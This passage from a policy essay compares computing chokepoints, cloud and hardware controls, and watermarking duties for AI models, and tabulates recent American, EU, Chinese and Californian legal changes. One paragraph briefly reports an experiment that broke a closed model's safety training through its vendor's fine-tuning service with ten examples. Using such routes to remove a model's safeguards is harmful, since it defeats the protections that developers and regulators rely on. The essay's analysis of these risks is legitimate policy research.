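| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| A large text model | 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | Several gaming cards, or a desktop computer with a large shared memory |
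| A very large text model | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

These figures are minimums because a program also needs memory for intermediate results and, with a text model, for the conversation so far. An image model may also need memory for a second model that processes the prompt.

A server with eight data-centre chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so most people who want to use a trillion-weight model have to rent one or use an inference host. But in 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of shared memory for about $10,000. The model's weights would nearly fill that memory, but two of these computers linked together can run the model slowly for one person. Serving thousands of people takes many servers, and suppliers can see which organisations buy or rent them.

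Computing controls can cover large-scale use of the biggest models, but the threshold in the present American rule is too high to cover a single rented server. A server with eight H100 chips reaches only about 1 per cent of it. Identity checks on all customers could cover that server because they would apply regardless of its size.

Marking rules mostly target image and voice models, which are outside the chokepoint because a person with a suitable gaming card does not need a data centre at any stage. California's duty covers only images, video and audio, and the EU's visible labels for deep fakes concern the same kinds of output. Producing images in bulk does not change this much. A small image model that makes a picture in nine seconds on a mid-range card can make 9,600 in a day, enough for a sizeable campaign of fake photographs.

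Video is a partial exception, since a clip takes far more computation than a single picture. But a forger with one graphics card can still generate a few seconds of video overnight, and may need only one convincing clip.

### How soon the best text models reach home machines

A chokepoint based on size could matter most for text models, but its usefulness depends on how long the size barrier lasts. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models.

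In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run open models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch's better-known 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, but it covered open models of any size, many of them too large for a home computer.

Epoch measured the gap with standard tests, and developers of small models may tune their models for them. A home model that matches last year's best on these tests is therefore probably somewhat weaker in use. The estimate is also more than a year old, and a shortage of fast memory or a jump in the size of the best models could lengthen the delay.

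Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

On these figures, controlling large-scale computing delays the spread of a given ability by about a year. That delay may matter a great deal for help with making a biological weapon, because governments could use the time to prepare defences. It does little for marking, because a text model from two years ago can already write a convincing letter to a newspaper, and no later control can remove it from the computers that have it.

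### Where the duties should go instead

When nobody can make a private user mark a picture, lawmakers have a reason to regulate firms they can reach instead. Researchers disagree about which firms to regulate.

De Gregorio would put marking duties on applications. He would aim any release controls at particular dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical software, and leave the rest of a model open. He also suggests limiting access to some sensitive components to users who have proved their identity. This approach would place few new demands on chip makers or cloud companies, but it would not stop a forger with a home-built program from producing unmarked pictures.

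Özcan and colleagues would intervene earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights. They want developers to open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, partly because licences are weak. They mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions, and conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms. Restricting publication suits rare and severe dangers much better than missing watermarks, which hardly justify withholding a model.

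Gomes wants to keep weights widely available and put the checks in hardware. He would hold platforms liable for hosting deployments that lack attestation, and companies liable for harm from the modified models they deploy. He also proposes an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

He argues that simply restricting open models would push their use somewhere less visible. People would turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and countries without their own data centres would depend even more on a few foreign companies. He expects that if monitored, affordable alternatives existed, more people would stay where auditors can see them, except those determined to evade oversight.

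The evidence for this displacement is mixed. The smuggling cases show that buyers get around a ban on chips, as Sastry and colleagues also expected, but not what people do when they lose access to open models. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees had avoided their employer's oversight, but public chatbots are hosted services whose operators can see every prompt, so the survey provides little evidence of a move to private machines.

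His point that hosted models also have weaknesses is stronger. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to break the safety training of one of its closed models with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But the company can inspect the training data customers submit and close their accounts, and nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

De Gregorio and Gomes also seem to disagree about hardware enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that protect data from the rest of the machine. De Gregorio lists them among the safeguards that stop mattering once the weights are public, while Gomes relies on them. The difference is mostly about whose hardware contains the enclave. An enclave on the developer's server cannot restrain a copy of the model running elsewhere, but one in the user's own chip might.

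The surveillance objection is strongest against controls built into the user's own chip. A graphics card that reported which programs it ran would reveal something about every owner, and most owners have never made a deepfake. A cloud company that had to check for marks would need to examine its customers' output, including that of hospitals and law firms. The company would also gain power, since it could decide which models were acceptable and its customers would have few alternatives. Sastry and colleagues raised both privacy and the concentration of power in 2024, and partly for those reasons they wanted to leave small-scale computing alone. Controls that followed their advice would miss the home user with an image model, and lawmakers would have to supervise ordinary computers to reach that user.

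### Which legal changes show a shift

Many recent laws on chips and cloud services have purposes other than securing marking or refusal, so they are not evidence that output duties are pushing control towards chokepoints.

| Legal change | What it controls | Does it serve an output duty? |
|---|---|---|
| California's hosting ban, from January 2027 | Downloads of systems that do not mark their output | Yes |
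| The European Commission's requests to app stores, a search engine and Meta | The spread of nudifier apps | Yes |
| China's checks by app stores and online platforms | AI apps and uploaded content | Yes |
| The EU Code's retreat from marks in weights | Which companies must build in a mark | Yes, but the drafters changed it because of the AI Act's scope |
| The 2024 US proposal on cloud identity checks | Foreign customers and the training of large models | No, it concerned cyber attacks |
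| The November 2026 US rule on remote access | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | No, it concerns export control |
| The US Chip Security Act, not yet law | The location of exported chips | No, it concerns smuggling |

California's hosting ban is the clearest example of a shift in pressure from the developer of a downloadable model, who cannot guarantee compliance, to the site that distributes it. The Commission's requests on nudifier apps show a similar preference in enforcement, since it is easier to write to Apple and Google than to find an anonymous operator. China gave platforms duties from the start, before it could learn whether the other duties worked.

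The EU Code fits the theory less well. Responsibility for marking shifted away from developers who publish weights and towards companies that build products, as the theory predicts. But the drafters made this change because of the scope of the AI Act, so they would probably have done the same even if marks in weights had been impossible to remove.

BIS has been adding to the American chip controls since 2022, before any of these marking duties took effect. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies evading existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia. The controls also loosen and tighten with trade policy, for reasons unrelated to watermarking. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced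 Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. By December, Congress was preparing to ban sales of a more powerful generation of chips for at least 18 months.

The 2024 proposal on identity checks comes closest to connecting the two subjects, because Biden's order on AI also asked for guidance on labelling AI-made content. But the order dealt with identity checks and labelling in separate provisions, and the proposed reports would not have covered a model's output.

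Requiring cloud companies to know where their customers are headquartered, and chips to report their location, would make it easier to introduce later rules for other purposes. For example, a government could also require cloud companies to identify every customer who rents a chip, then use the records to find the operators of illegal image services. Enforcing marking would be a much larger step, because cloud companies would have to examine what their customers produce, which none of these American measures requires.
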